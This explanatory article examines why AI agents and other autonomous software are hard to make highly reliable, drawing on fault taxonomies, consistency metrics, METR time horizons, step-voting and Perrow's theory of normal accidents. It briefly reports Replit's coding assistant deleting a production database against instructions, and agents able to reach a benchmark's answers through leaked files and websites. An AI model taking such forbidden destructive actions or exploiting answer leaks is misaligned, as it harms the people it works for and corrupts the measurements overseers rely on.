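# Why complex autonomous software is hard and expensive to make highly reliable

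## What reliability means for software that acts on its own

In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does what it must for a stated time or number of tasks, under stated conditions. Autonomous software chooses actions and carries them out with little or no human approval. Driverless cars, inspection drones and warehouse robots depend on it, as do newer systems called AI agents, in which a language model chooses the actions and other programs execute them. Many of these systems work well most of the time. Making them work almost always is a separate and much more expensive problem. Even defining that problem takes some care, because a system's reliability depends on what counts as a failure and on the work the system is given.

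### The parts of an agent

An online shop might use an agent to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a lamp arrived broken, the agent looks up the order, checks the shop's policy, sends the money through a payment service, updates the order's status in a database and writes back to the customer.

At each step, a language model receives the text so far and chooses the next action, which it writes as text. It cannot access the database directly. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, reads that text, turns it into a call to a tool (the order lookup, the payment service, the database), returns the result to the model and determines when to stop. The harness also holds the agent's instructions, its permissions (such as refunds up to $100) and its memory, meaning whatever carries over from one step or conversation to the next. A larger shop might add a second agent to look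 for fraud, and the first agent would then depend on it.

Each of these parts can go wrong. *Understanding Bugs in Modern Agentic Frameworks* (2026) sorts the causes of 409 bugs, and one category covers harnesses that cannot read the model's output because its format varied. *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI* (Shah, Morovati and colleagues, 2026) examines 385 faults from 40 open-source agent projects and gives examples for most of the other parts. A bad setting in Langflow made the same pipeline run several times and duplicated its tool calls; in the lamp case, the customer would get two refunds. CAMEL mishandled the timestamps on stored memories. SWE-agent passed badly structured arguments to its tools, and a fault in crewAI's delegation logic kept coworker agents from running. MindsDB suppressed the errors from a database deletion, so later steps could continue as if the deletion had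 worked.

A permission is a rule that other software enforces. It can be too narrow, which merely stops the work, or too wide. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the case of Replit's coding assistant, which deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. Those instructions were only text for the model to read, and no other software enforced them.

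In Shah and colleagues' sample, the largest group of faults (155) was in infrastructure such as library versions, installation and error handling, while 86 were in the agent's reasoning and control. The sample consists of problems that developers reported and repaired, mostly in frameworks. A model's bad judgement seldom leads to a code fix, so these proportions describe the software around the model and don't show how reliable the models are or how often agents go wrong in use.

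### Fault, error and failure

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes three terms that everyday speech treats as interchangeable. A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of an error, such as a mistaken line of code. Faults can lie dormant until some input activates them, and many errors never cause a failure because a later step overwrites the bad value or nothing ever reads it. When a component fails, its failure acts as a fault in the system that contains it.

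A bug in Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, went through all three stages while the model stayed the same. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), the company shipped a change on March 26 to clear the model's old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour, but the software cleared it again on every later turn. The fault was the mistaken code, which had no effect in sessions without such a long pause. The error was a conversation history that lacked the reasons for earlier steps, and the failure was an agent that repeated itself and chose odd tools. The change had passed human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and staff use of the product, and engineers needed more than a week to find the cause.

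### What reliability leaves out

Availability is a system's readiness to deliver correct service, while reliability is the continuity of that service. A system that fails for one second every hour is available 99.97% of the time, yet it cannot finish a two-hour job without interruption. A machine that runs for a year without trouble and then spends a month in repair suits the two-hour job well, although it is available only about 92% of the time.

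Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences. A driverless car that has pulled over in a well-chosen spot and will not move is safe, but it is unavailable and has failed as transport. Conversely, a drug pump that always delivers the programmed dose is reliable, but it is unsafe if it accepts a dose ten times too large.

A program is correct if it matches its specification on every input, which is a stricter demand than reliability. An accounting program that miscalculates on 29 February is incorrect, but it is perfectly reliable for a firm that replaces it before the next leap year. Correctness is weaker in one way, because a program can match its specification exactly and still do something its users find unacceptable. Avižienis and colleagues count that as a failure too, with the fault in the specification.

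Reliability also differs from capability, which is roughly what a system can do at its best. A pocket calculator can do very little but almost never makes a mistake. A language model may solve a hard problem on one attempt and fail on the next. Rabanser and colleagues measured reliability and capability separately and found that reliability had improved much less.

### Why failures look random

Software does not wear out the way a bearing does. The copy of a program that runs today can be bit for bit the copy that ran last year, and its faults have been there since somebody wrote them. Littlewood (2000) explains in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* that a program that has failed on some input will fail on it again whenever exactly the same circumstances recur, until someone removes the fault. The fault is not random, but nobody knows when the next input that triggers it will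 arrive, and that uncertainty is enough to make probability the right way to describe the program's reliability.

Long-running programs can slowly degrade as they leak memory or accumulate rounding errors, which engineers call software aging. The underlying cause is still a design fault. Avižienis and colleagues describe most of the remaining faults in large systems as elusive, because they appear only under rare combinations of internal state and outside requests, which developers struggle to reproduce. A language model also usually picks its words partly by chance, so an agent that uses one can succeed at a request on one attempt and fail at it on another.

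Faults also differ enormously in how often they cause failures. Littlewood reproduces data that Adams published in 1984 on nine IBM software products. About a third of the faults were so rare that each would appear roughly once in 5,000 years of operation, while the most troublesome class appeared about every 19 months. The published rates for the first product in the table imply that the 0.7% of faults that appear most often would produce around 42% of all failures, and the rarest third less than 1%. A count of known bugs is therefore a poor measure of reliability. Rare faults still matter to anyone running many copies, since 5,000 installations would together encounter a 5,000-year fault about once a year.

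How much a fault matters depends on the operational profile, which is the mix of inputs and conditions a system meets in use and how often each occurs. If a share pᵢ of the work is of type i, and the system fails on that type with probability fᵢ, the probability of failure per task is the sum of pᵢ × fᵢ over all types. Suppose the refund agent fails once in 10,000 ordinary orders and once in 100 orders that mix two currencies. It fails about once in 5,000 tasks in a shop where 1% of orders are mixed, and about once in 330 in a shop where 30% are.

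So a program's reliability can only be stated for a particular environment. Littlewood adds that engineers could not, at the time of writing, test a program in one environment and use the standard models to predict how reliable it would be in another. The Claude Code bug, for example, appeared only after a long pause, and an unrelated change to the display happened to suppress it in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic's testers missed it even when they tried the public version.

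### Units and targets

For work that arrives as separate tasks, the natural measure of reliability is the probability of failure per task, or "per demand" for a protection system that acts only when called on. For continuous work, it is the number of failures per hour, or the inverse, the mean time between failures. If failures arrive at a constant rate, the chance of running for a time t without one is e^(−t/m), where m is the mean time between failures. A system with a mean of 1,000 hours therefore has only a 37% chance of running for the next 1,000 hours without failing.

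People in the software industry often measure reliability in "nines", so 99.9% is three nines and 99.999% is five. What three nines means in practice depends on what is being measured. A service with three nines of availability can be down for almost nine hours a year. An agent that completes 99.9% of its tasks successfully fails at one in a thousand, which is about one failure an hour if it does a thousand tasks an hour.

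| System | Target | What it amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer web service (illustrative) | 99.9% available | Nearly 9 hours down a year |
| Sizewell B nuclear plant, protection software | 10⁻³ per demand | One missed response in 1,000 |
| US air traffic control replacement, from 1994 | 5 minutes down a year | Five nines of availability |
| The same project, originally | 3 seconds down a year | Seven nines of availability |
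| Airliner, major failure condition | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour | At most about one in 100,000 hours |
| Airliner, hazardous failure condition | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | At most about one in 10 million hours |
| Airliner, catastrophic failure condition | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less | At most about one in 114,000 years of nonstop flight |

The rows can't be strictly ranked because their units differ. One missed response in 1,000 is less lax for a reactor than it sounds, because demands on a protection system are rare and, at Sizewell, a much simpler hard-wired system backs up the software.

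The airliner figures come from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), whose *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines a catastrophic failure condition as one that would kill several people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The limit of one in a billion applies to each such condition separately. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators aim for less than one accident in 10 million hours from all systems together, and if a large aircraft has about 100 conditions that could cause a fatal accident, each is allowed a hundredth of that rate. The rate is an average over the whole life of every aircraft of the type. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, accumulates 75 million hours. One such condition would occur 0.075 times on average in that time, so the manufacturer does not expect it to happen at all.

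The number is not a measured software failure rate, though people sometimes quote it as one. The FAA treats its probabilities as an aid to engineering judgement and states that they are not accident-rate goals. For complex systems, it accepts a disciplined development process as the safeguard against design mistakes, because nobody can test every state or run enough tests to directly show a rate of one failure in a billion hours.

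### Independence and the product rule

Designers achieve a failure rate of once in a billion hours by combining parts, not by building a single part that reliable. The combined figure depends on the parts failing independently, which means that knowing one has failed does not change the probability that another has. If two parts are independent, the probability that both fail is the product of their separate probabilities (the product rule). Two independent channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands therefore fail together once in a million demands.

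By the same rule, a chain in which every step has to succeed is less reliable than its individual steps. If five steps each succeed 99.9% of the time, the probability that all five succeed is 0.999⁵, or about 99.5%.

When parts tend to fail together, the calculation for the chain underestimates its reliability, and the calculation for the backup channels overestimates theirs. If the five steps in the chain always failed on the same occasions, the chain would succeed 99.9% of the time, more often than the rule predicts. If the two backup channels always failed together, the pair would fail once in 1,000 demands, a thousand times more often than the rule predicts. The FAA therefore treats a set of failures as a single failure unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent, and it does not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

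### What autonomy adds

Most of this applies to any software. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026), a report from a workshop of specialists, acknowledges this but argues that the problems become more pressing when systems make decisions with little or no human oversight.

A person who approves each action acts as a second check on the software. If the refund agent proposes a wrong action once in 100 tasks and a clerk catches nine in ten of those, a wrong action takes effect once in 1,000 tasks. The clerk would probably catch fewer, since people are most likely to miss mistakes that look plausible. Without the clerk, the rate returns to one in 100, even though the software hasn't changed. Some users remove this check. According to Anthropic figures reposted by CFA UK, a society of investment professionals, new users of Claude Code let the agent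 run with every action approved automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still supervising it, but by watching actions as they happened rather than checking them beforehand. The difference may be small for a file edit, which the user can reverse, but by the time a user sees a payment, the money has already gone.

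Autonomy also widens the range of inputs that software must handle. The FAA's guidance for aircraft engineers includes tables of accepted probabilities for outside conditions, such as 10⁻² per flight hour for icing from unusually large droplets. If a condition has no accepted figure, the applicant must justify one or assume that the condition is certain. No such table exists for the messages that customers send to a shop, or for the web pages and tool results that an agent reads while working on an answer. Even ordinary inputs can cause faults. In one that Shah and colleagues collected, Langflow could not download a project because its file name contained Cyrillic letters.

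## Consistency between runs and errors over long tasks

The Langflow fault with Cyrillic file names is easy to reproduce because the download fails every time. Failures caused by randomness in a model's choice of words are harder to reproduce. An average success rate does not distinguish between these two kinds of failure.

Suppose two agents each handle 90% of a shop's refund requests correctly. The first always fails on the same tenth of requests, perhaps those that mix two currencies. The second has a 10% chance of failing on every attempt, whatever the request. If each agent handled every request eight times, the first would get 90% of the requests right all eight times, while the second would do so for only about 43% (0.9⁸).

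The shop can use the predictable agent if it sends mixed-currency orders to a clerk. It has no such remedy for the erratic agent, which will also give customers different answers in identical cases. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline agent that, under the same policy, approves a refund on three attempts out of five and denies it on the other two. The airline would risk its reputation and possibly a lawsuit.

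Researchers summarise repeated attempts with two measures. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, while pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If pₜ is the agent's chance of success on task t, then:

- pass@k is the average over all tasks of 1 − (1 − pₜ)ᵏ
- pass^k is the average over all tasks of pₜᵏ

For a single attempt, both measures equal the ordinary success rate. With more attempts, pass@k rises and pass^k falls, except on tasks where the agent always succeeds or always fails. The predictable agent scores 90% on both however often it tries. The erratic agent scores 43% on pass^8 but more than 99.99999% on pass@8, so it looks better than the predictable agent on pass@8.

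Pass@k is useful when something can easily pick out the good attempt, such as a programmer's test suite or a proof checker. Pass^k suits a job that recurs and takes effect each time, such as a nightly transfer of stock records. The average success rate only sets limits on pass^k. An agent that averages 90% can have a pass^8 anywhere from 43%, if it is equally likely to fail every task, to 90%, if it always fails the same tasks. Finding where an agent falls in that range requires running the same tasks repeatedly.

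### How consistent agents are

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University did this for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used two benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, working with files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, an agent handles requests for refunds, changes and cancellations from simulated airline customers. They used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found mistakes in the remaining 24.

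Each model attempted each task five times. Where the model allowed it, the group set the temperature (which controls how much chance enters the choice of words) to zero. Repeated runs still differed, because servers can add numbers in a different order depending on their load, and the tiny rounding differences that result can change which word the model picks. An agent tuned for accuracy may need a higher temperature, so the group warns that its results may overstate how consistent such agents are.

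The study has twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics cover | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, the same kinds of action, the same order of actions and a similar cost | Little improvement |
| Robustness | Whether success survives tool faults, changed data formats and reworded requests | Most models already near the maximum for faults and formats; modest gains for rewording |
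| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines both | Confidence matches success better; separation has improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how serious the breaches are | Markedly fewer breaches; wrong charges and refunds remain the most common |

The overall reliability score is an average of the first three groups. The researchers report safety separately because an average would hide a rare disaster.

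The paper scores outcome consistency on each task as (2p̂ − 1)², where p̂ is the share of runs in which the agent succeeded. Over five runs, five successes or five failures score 1, four successes score 0.36, and three score 0.04. An early version of the paper mistakenly scored every task with mixed results as zero, so an agent that succeeded in four of five runs appeared as inconsistent as one that succeeded about half the time. Four readers pointed out the error, and the final version uses the corrected formula.

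An agent that fails the same tasks on every run still counts as consistent, so the consistency score means little without the success rate. The least accurate of the 15 agents on the leaderboard in Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* succeeds only 17% of the time, but its outcome consistency of 0.80 is higher than that of ten others.

The three most accurate agents succeed on 79% or 80% of attempts and score between 0.81 and 0.87 for outcome consistency. If their failures were spread randomly across all tasks, the expected score over five runs would be just under 0.5. Most of their failures therefore fall on the same tasks each time, which makes them closer to the predictable agent than to the erratic one. They are still far from dependable, because even the most accurate agent, which scores 0.85, succeeded in some runs and failed in others on between a sixth and a quarter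 of the tasks. Five runs also miss some inconsistency, since an agent with a 95% chance of success on a task will succeed in all five runs 77% of the time.

Reliability lagged further behind accuracy on some benchmarks than on others. Over 24 months of releases, reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely at all on GAIA. For the final version, the researchers added GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and two newer Gemini models. All were noticeably more accurate than earlier models, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The researchers tentatively suggest that the benchmarks differ because τ-bench's structured tasks leave fewer ways to go wrong. Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to tackle a problem and don't always use the same one.

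Accuracy and reliability are measured on different scales, so the contrast between them is less stark than it sounds. From the least to the most accurate agent on the leaderboard, accuracy rises from 17% to 80%, which closes about three quarters of the gap to perfection. The reliability score rises from 0.69 to 0.85, which closes about half of its gap. Reliability lags by this measure, but it still improves. The researchers accept that a perfectly accurate agent would be perfectly consistent, but argue that current agents are far from perfect and that two agents with the same accuracy can differ greatly in how dependable they are.

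The harness also affected the results. An audit found three ways for agents to reach GAIA's answers: a file in their working directory contained them, file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and some agents went straight to websites that host copies. The group closed all three and added a missing software component whose absence had made every task with an Excel file fail. These faults distort consistency as well as accuracy, because an agent gets the same result on every run if it can look up the answer or can't open the spreadsheet.

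Quality remains a problem in even newer models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, on real tasks from that research group. None met the standard that Epoch sets for employees. This result doesn't measure consistency, because a model can miss a standard in the same way every time or only occasionally.

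### Many steps in one task

A long task resembles a series of repeated attempts, because the agent has to get one step after another right. If each of n steps succeeds independently with probability p, the whole task succeeds with probability pⁿ. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right has about an even chance of finishing 70 steps without an error (0.99⁷⁰ ≈ 0.49). Over 1,000 steps, its chance is about one in 23,000.

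The same formula gives the accuracy a long task requires. When errors are rare, the probability of failure is roughly the number of steps times the error rate per step. To complete 1,000 steps 99% of the time, an agent can therefore make only about one error in 100,000 steps. That is one-thousandth the error rate of the agent with 99% accuracy per step. This helps explain why companies tend to limit agents in production to a few steps.

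This arithmetic relies on three assumptions that are not exactly true: all steps are equally risky, errors are independent, and no error can be repaired. People often use it to argue that agents can never do long work.

Differences in error rate between steps affect the result least. As long as errors are rare, the chance of success depends almost entirely on the sum of the steps' error rates. If 99 steps each fail once in 10,000 times and one step fails 40% of the time, the task succeeds about 59% of the time, compared with 66% if all 100 steps had the average error rate. These differences do affect which steps are worth improving. Making the 99 easy steps perfect would raise the success rate only to 60%, so almost all the possible gain comes from improving the hard step.

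Dependence between errors matters far more, because an agent can complete many more long tasks if its errors are concentrated in some of them. For example, an agent might make no errors on half of its tasks, because it understands them, and err on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is 1% at the outset, the same as before. Over 70 steps it succeeds 62% of the time, compared with 49% under the formula. Over 1,000 steps it still succeeds on half of its tasks, compared with almost none under the formula.

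Agents also correct errors. If an agent with a 1% error rate per step notices and corrects nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate falls to 0.1%, and its chance of completing 70 steps successfully rises from 49% to 93%. The Princeton study offers some evidence that agents can recover from errors. The researchers made tools fail with a probability of 20%, using timeouts, error messages and other faults, and most models completed nearly as many tasks as before. Recovery is easier in such tests, though, because an error message shows the agent that something went wrong. An agent cannot recover from a mistake it has no sign of, such as the failed deletion that MindsDB did not report. It may also base later steps on the mistake, which makes further errors more likely.

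Some of the recovery in real work also comes from people. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examines the company's own use of coding agents. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI, people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours. OpenAI's success charts also leave out tasks with an uncertain outcome. An agent that finishes a day's work with two corrections from a colleague is useful, but its success is weak evidence of what it would have done alone.

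### Whether the risk falls as a task goes on

The most widely used data on long tasks come from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, gives agents tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and estimates how long each task would take a human expert. It then fits a curve to each agent's success rate against the human time. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives a 50% success rate. The horizon measures difficulty in human hours, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete much faster than people do.

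A curve of success rate against task length can be read as a survival curve, like those doctors use for patients. The hazard is the chance that an agent that has not yet failed will fail in the next minute. If the hazard is constant, the same fraction of the remaining runs fails each minute, and an agent with a 50% horizon of T completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T), which is pⁿ with minutes in place of steps.

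The philosopher Toby Ord had proposed a constant hazard as a starting assumption because it was the simplest curve and fitted METR's data reasonably well. He dropped it in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026) because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a Weibull curve to the same data. The Weibull curve adds one parameter, the shape c, so that the probability of success becomes 2^(−(t/T)^c). The hazard is constant when c is 1, grows when c is above 1, as in an ageing machine, and falls when c is below 1.

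A better fit alone would have proved little, because a curve with an extra parameter always fits at least as well. Ord was convinced because the shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. Most values were close to 0.6 and had hardly changed over the years. Newer models had improved because their hazard was lower throughout, not because it fell faster. For humans on the same tasks, the shape parameter was about 0.37.

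For a given 50% horizon, a lower shape parameter raises the success rate on tasks longer than the horizon but reduces it on shorter ones. If the horizon is 10 hours, an agent with a constant hazard would complete a 40-hour task 6% of the time, compared with 20% for an agent with a shape of 0.6. But the task length at which the agent succeeds 99% of the time would be about 30 seconds with a shape of 0.6, compared with about 9 minutes with a constant hazard.

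The data can't show whether an agent becomes less likely to make an error as it works through a task, because they record only whether it passed or failed tasks of different lengths, not when it went wrong. The imaginary agent that understands half of its tasks would produce the same pattern, even though its chance of error on any given task stays the same from step to step. Its overall error rate is 1% at the first step. After 100 steps, most of the runs without an error are on tasks it understands, so the error rate for the remaining runs is only about 0.2%.

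METR's results for GPT-5, a 2025 model, suggest that such a mixture is part of the explanation. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its average success rate was near 50%. If it had an even chance on each task with mixed results, its pass^8 would be about 33%, compared with 0.4% if it had an even chance on every task.

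The time humans need for a task may also be a poor measure of how hard it is for AI. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between 2 and 30 minutes, tasks hardly got harder for AI, while beyond that range difficulty rose at a nearly steady rate. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Where longer tasks are no harder, the hazard per minute will appear to be zero, whatever the agent is doing.

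### The 99% horizon

METR itself uses a log-logistic curve and gives the horizon at any success rate p as h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β), where h is the 50% horizon and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), and the 99% horizon is h × (1/99)^(1/β).

*tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) reported at the time that METR's time horizons for GPT-5 were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success and 25 minutes at 80%. If the hazard, or the rate of failure at each moment of a task, were constant, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 gives 21 minutes, much closer to METR's figure. The two horizons were further apart for Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026, at about 12 hours for 50% and a little over one hour for 80%.

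The table applies each curve to an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours. The log-logistic row uses the slope that GPT-5's two figures imply.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon | Success on a 40-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 9 minutes | 6% |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 (typical agent) | 1.5 hours | 30 seconds | 20% |
| Weibull, shape 0.37 (humans) | 28 minutes | 0.4 seconds | 31% |
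| Log-logistic, GPT-5's slope | 1.8 hours | 2 minutes | 24% |

The curves roughly agree in the middle and then diverge. The 99% column is not reliable if read literally, because its figure for humans is 0.4 seconds, which is too short for a meaningful software task. Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted METR's data slightly better than the Weibull. Ord reports that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the log-logistic curve does. This gap is wider than the one in the table because it depends on the slope of each fit. Ord leans slightly towards the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before seeing the data, but he concludes that the 99% horizon is deeply uncertain.

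Even the 80% horizon is sensitive to a few odd failures. Under the logistic fit, success on very short tasks is almost certain, so failures on some of them flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by changing all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. METR also tried a curve with a ceiling of 99.5%, to allow for some chance of failing even a trivial task. That curve has no 99.9% horizon, because no task is short enough to reach that success rate. Several of the curves predicted results that METR had held back about equally well, so the data give little basis for choosing between them.

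METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would require many more tasks, and they would have to be very short, which makes them harder to design and human completion times harder to measure. The result would also depend heavily on the method of analysis and on broken tasks, since one impossible task in a hundred would limit even a perfect agent to 99%.

Performance on long tasks is also hard to measure. Of the 228 tasks in the suite, 31 would take a person eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had timed people on only five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that if the human times were systematically off by as much as people usually differ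 from one another, all horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues titled METR's November 2026 update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*.

Estimates of how fast time horizons grow are more reliable than estimates of their length. In ErnestScribbler's variations, the doubling time changed by less than 10%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, because those at 50% and 80% have done so. The stable shape Hamilton found supports this, since a fixed shape makes the 99% horizon a fixed fraction of the 50% horizon. But that fraction is so small that, when the 50% horizon is 10 hours, the 99% horizon would need about six doublings to reach 10 hours if the hazard is constant, and about ten if the shape is 0.6. According to Cotra, horizons doubled a little less than twice a year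 from 2019 to 2025. At that pace, six doublings would take a little over three years and ten would take a little over five.

These tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and success criteria that a program can check. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with internal data from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of that gap may come from the extrapolation, since METR had not measured those models on its own tasks, and the companies' tasks were of a different kind. The gap is still a good reason not to promise a customer the benchmark figure.

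### Voting on every step

One way to keep small errors from accumulating over a long task is to correct each one before the next step begins. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues built a system called MAKER on this principle and tested it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. Without error correction, a model that got 99% of its moves right would have essentially no chance of finishing.

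MAKER works as follows:

1. The system asks a language model for one move only. The request contains the strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the discs and the previous move, but not the long history of the game.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results.
3. Ordinary code discards suspect replies, meaning those that run too long or break the required format. A model that has become confused often produces one or the other, so its answer is more likely to be wrong.
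4. The system repeats the request until one answer has k more votes than any other.
5. That answer becomes the starting position for the next move.

Suppose that each vote is right with probability p and that all wrong votes go to the same wrong answer, which is the worst case. Swapping the right and wrong votes in any sequence where the right answer wins produces a sequence where the wrong answer wins. The winner always has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the first sequence is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as the second. The odds that the vote picks the right answer are therefore (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1.

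If each vote is right 99% of the time, an answer that leads by k votes has odds of 99ᵏ to 1 of being correct. With a lead of three votes, the odds are about 970,000 to 1, and a million steps in a row all succeed about 36% of the time. With a lead of four, the odds are about 96 million to 1, and the chance that all million steps succeed rises to 99%. Requiring a lead of four instead of three raises the average from about three votes per step to about four, which is only a third more model calls. Because each extra vote of lead multiplies the odds by 99, the required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. A lead of six would be enough for a billion steps.

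The number of votes needed rises quickly as the model becomes less accurate. Suppose the system must complete a million steps about 99% of the time. If each vote is 90% accurate, the winning answer needs a lead of nine votes, which takes about 11 votes per step. At 60% accuracy, it needs a lead of 46, which takes about 230 votes per step.

MAKER completed all the moves without an error, which refutes the idea that a language model's error rate alone limits the length of the tasks it can complete. But the conditions were favourable. Every request included the strategy for working out the steps, each step had one right answer, and code could check whether two replies agreed. In ordinary work, much of the difficulty lies in deciding what the steps should be. Two good replies to an angry customer can also have no sentence in common, so there is no simple way to count them as votes for the same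 answer. Voting also has to happen before the action, because a shop can compare four proposed refunds but should pay only one.

The calculation also assumes that votes are independent and that the right answer is more likely than any wrong one at every step. Repeated calls to one model can all misread the request in the same way, and mixing different models helps less than one might hope because they share errors too. When a wrong answer is more likely than the right one, voting lowers accuracy. If a model picks the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer 60% of the time, a vote that requires a lead of four is right only about 16% of the time. One such step in a million-step task would cap the chance of completing the whole task correctly at about 16%, and requiring a larger lead would lower it further.

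## Complexity and coupling between parts

The million steps in MAKER form a chain. Each step receives one position of the discs and passes one on, so a mistake can travel along only one path. Most working systems have many more connections. In the refund agent, the order lookup, the payment service, the database and the memory can all affect one another, and a customer may get the wrong refund because two parts that each work correctly interact badly.

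### Three meanings of complexity

People who call a program complex may mean that it is large, that its parts can affect one another in many ways, or that nobody can easily predict what it will do. These properties often occur together, but not always. A table of every postcode in a country is large but completely predictable. Two ten-line programs that write to the same file are small, yet its contents may depend on which program finishes first.

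The number of possible interactions in a system grows much faster than the number of parts. A system with n parts has n(n − 1)/2 pairs of parts, so 10 parts form 45 pairs and 100 parts form 4,950. Combinations of settings grow faster still. A program with n on-off settings has 2ⁿ possible combinations, so 30 settings have more than a billion, which would take 34 years to test at one per second.

There is no formula for predictability, because it depends on the person as well as the program. Hochstein (2026) argues in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* that AI agents are the most complex software systems people have built. Their complexity lets them handle a wide range of situations but also makes their behaviour hard to reason about when something goes wrong.

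### Perrow's argument

The sociologist Charles Perrow developed the best-known argument that complexity leads to accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, and published it in *Normal Accidents* (1984). Dulac, Marais and Leveson explain in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2011) that Perrow described systems along two dimensions. Interactive complexity is the potential for unplanned interactions between parts, in sequences that operators cannot see or immediately understand. Coupling is the degree to which a change in one part quickly affects others.

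A system can be complex or tightly coupled without being both. According to *Normal Accidents*, a summary from AHRQ, the US agency for health-care research, many health-care organisations are complex in Perrow's sense, but only hospitals are also tightly coupled. Tightly coupled processes must finish within a certain time once they have begun. The refund agent is tightly coupled to the payment service if its refunds go out at once. If they wait in a queue until the next morning, the coupling is looser, and a clerk who notices something odd can still cancel them.

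The argument has four premises:

1. Possible interactions grow faster than the number of parts.
2. Nobody can foresee or test all of them.
3. Some of the unforeseen interactions are harmful.
4. In a tightly coupled system, the harm spreads before anyone can understand it and step in.

Perrow concluded that a system with both properties will sooner or later have a serious accident, however careful its operators are. Psych Safety's *Normal Accidents* points out that "normal" in Perrow's title means that such accidents are inherent in the system, not that they are frequent. In his view, extra safeguards cannot rule out these accidents, because safeguards are also parts and add interactions of their own. At the Fermi reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted. Perrow therefore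 thought that nobody should build such systems where an accident would be extremely serious.

The Three Mile Island accident fits several explanations. A relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave partly contradictory readings, and operators made important decisions while they misunderstood the reactor's condition. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (2026) accepts Perrow's reading but also blames a culture of informal workarounds, which had left actual practice far from the written procedures. Dulac and colleagues, by contrast, cite the accident as a case in which operators followed their training instructions.

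The argument also doesn't include a rate, and an engineer with a reliability target needs one. "Sooner or later" could mean once a year or once in 10 million years.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

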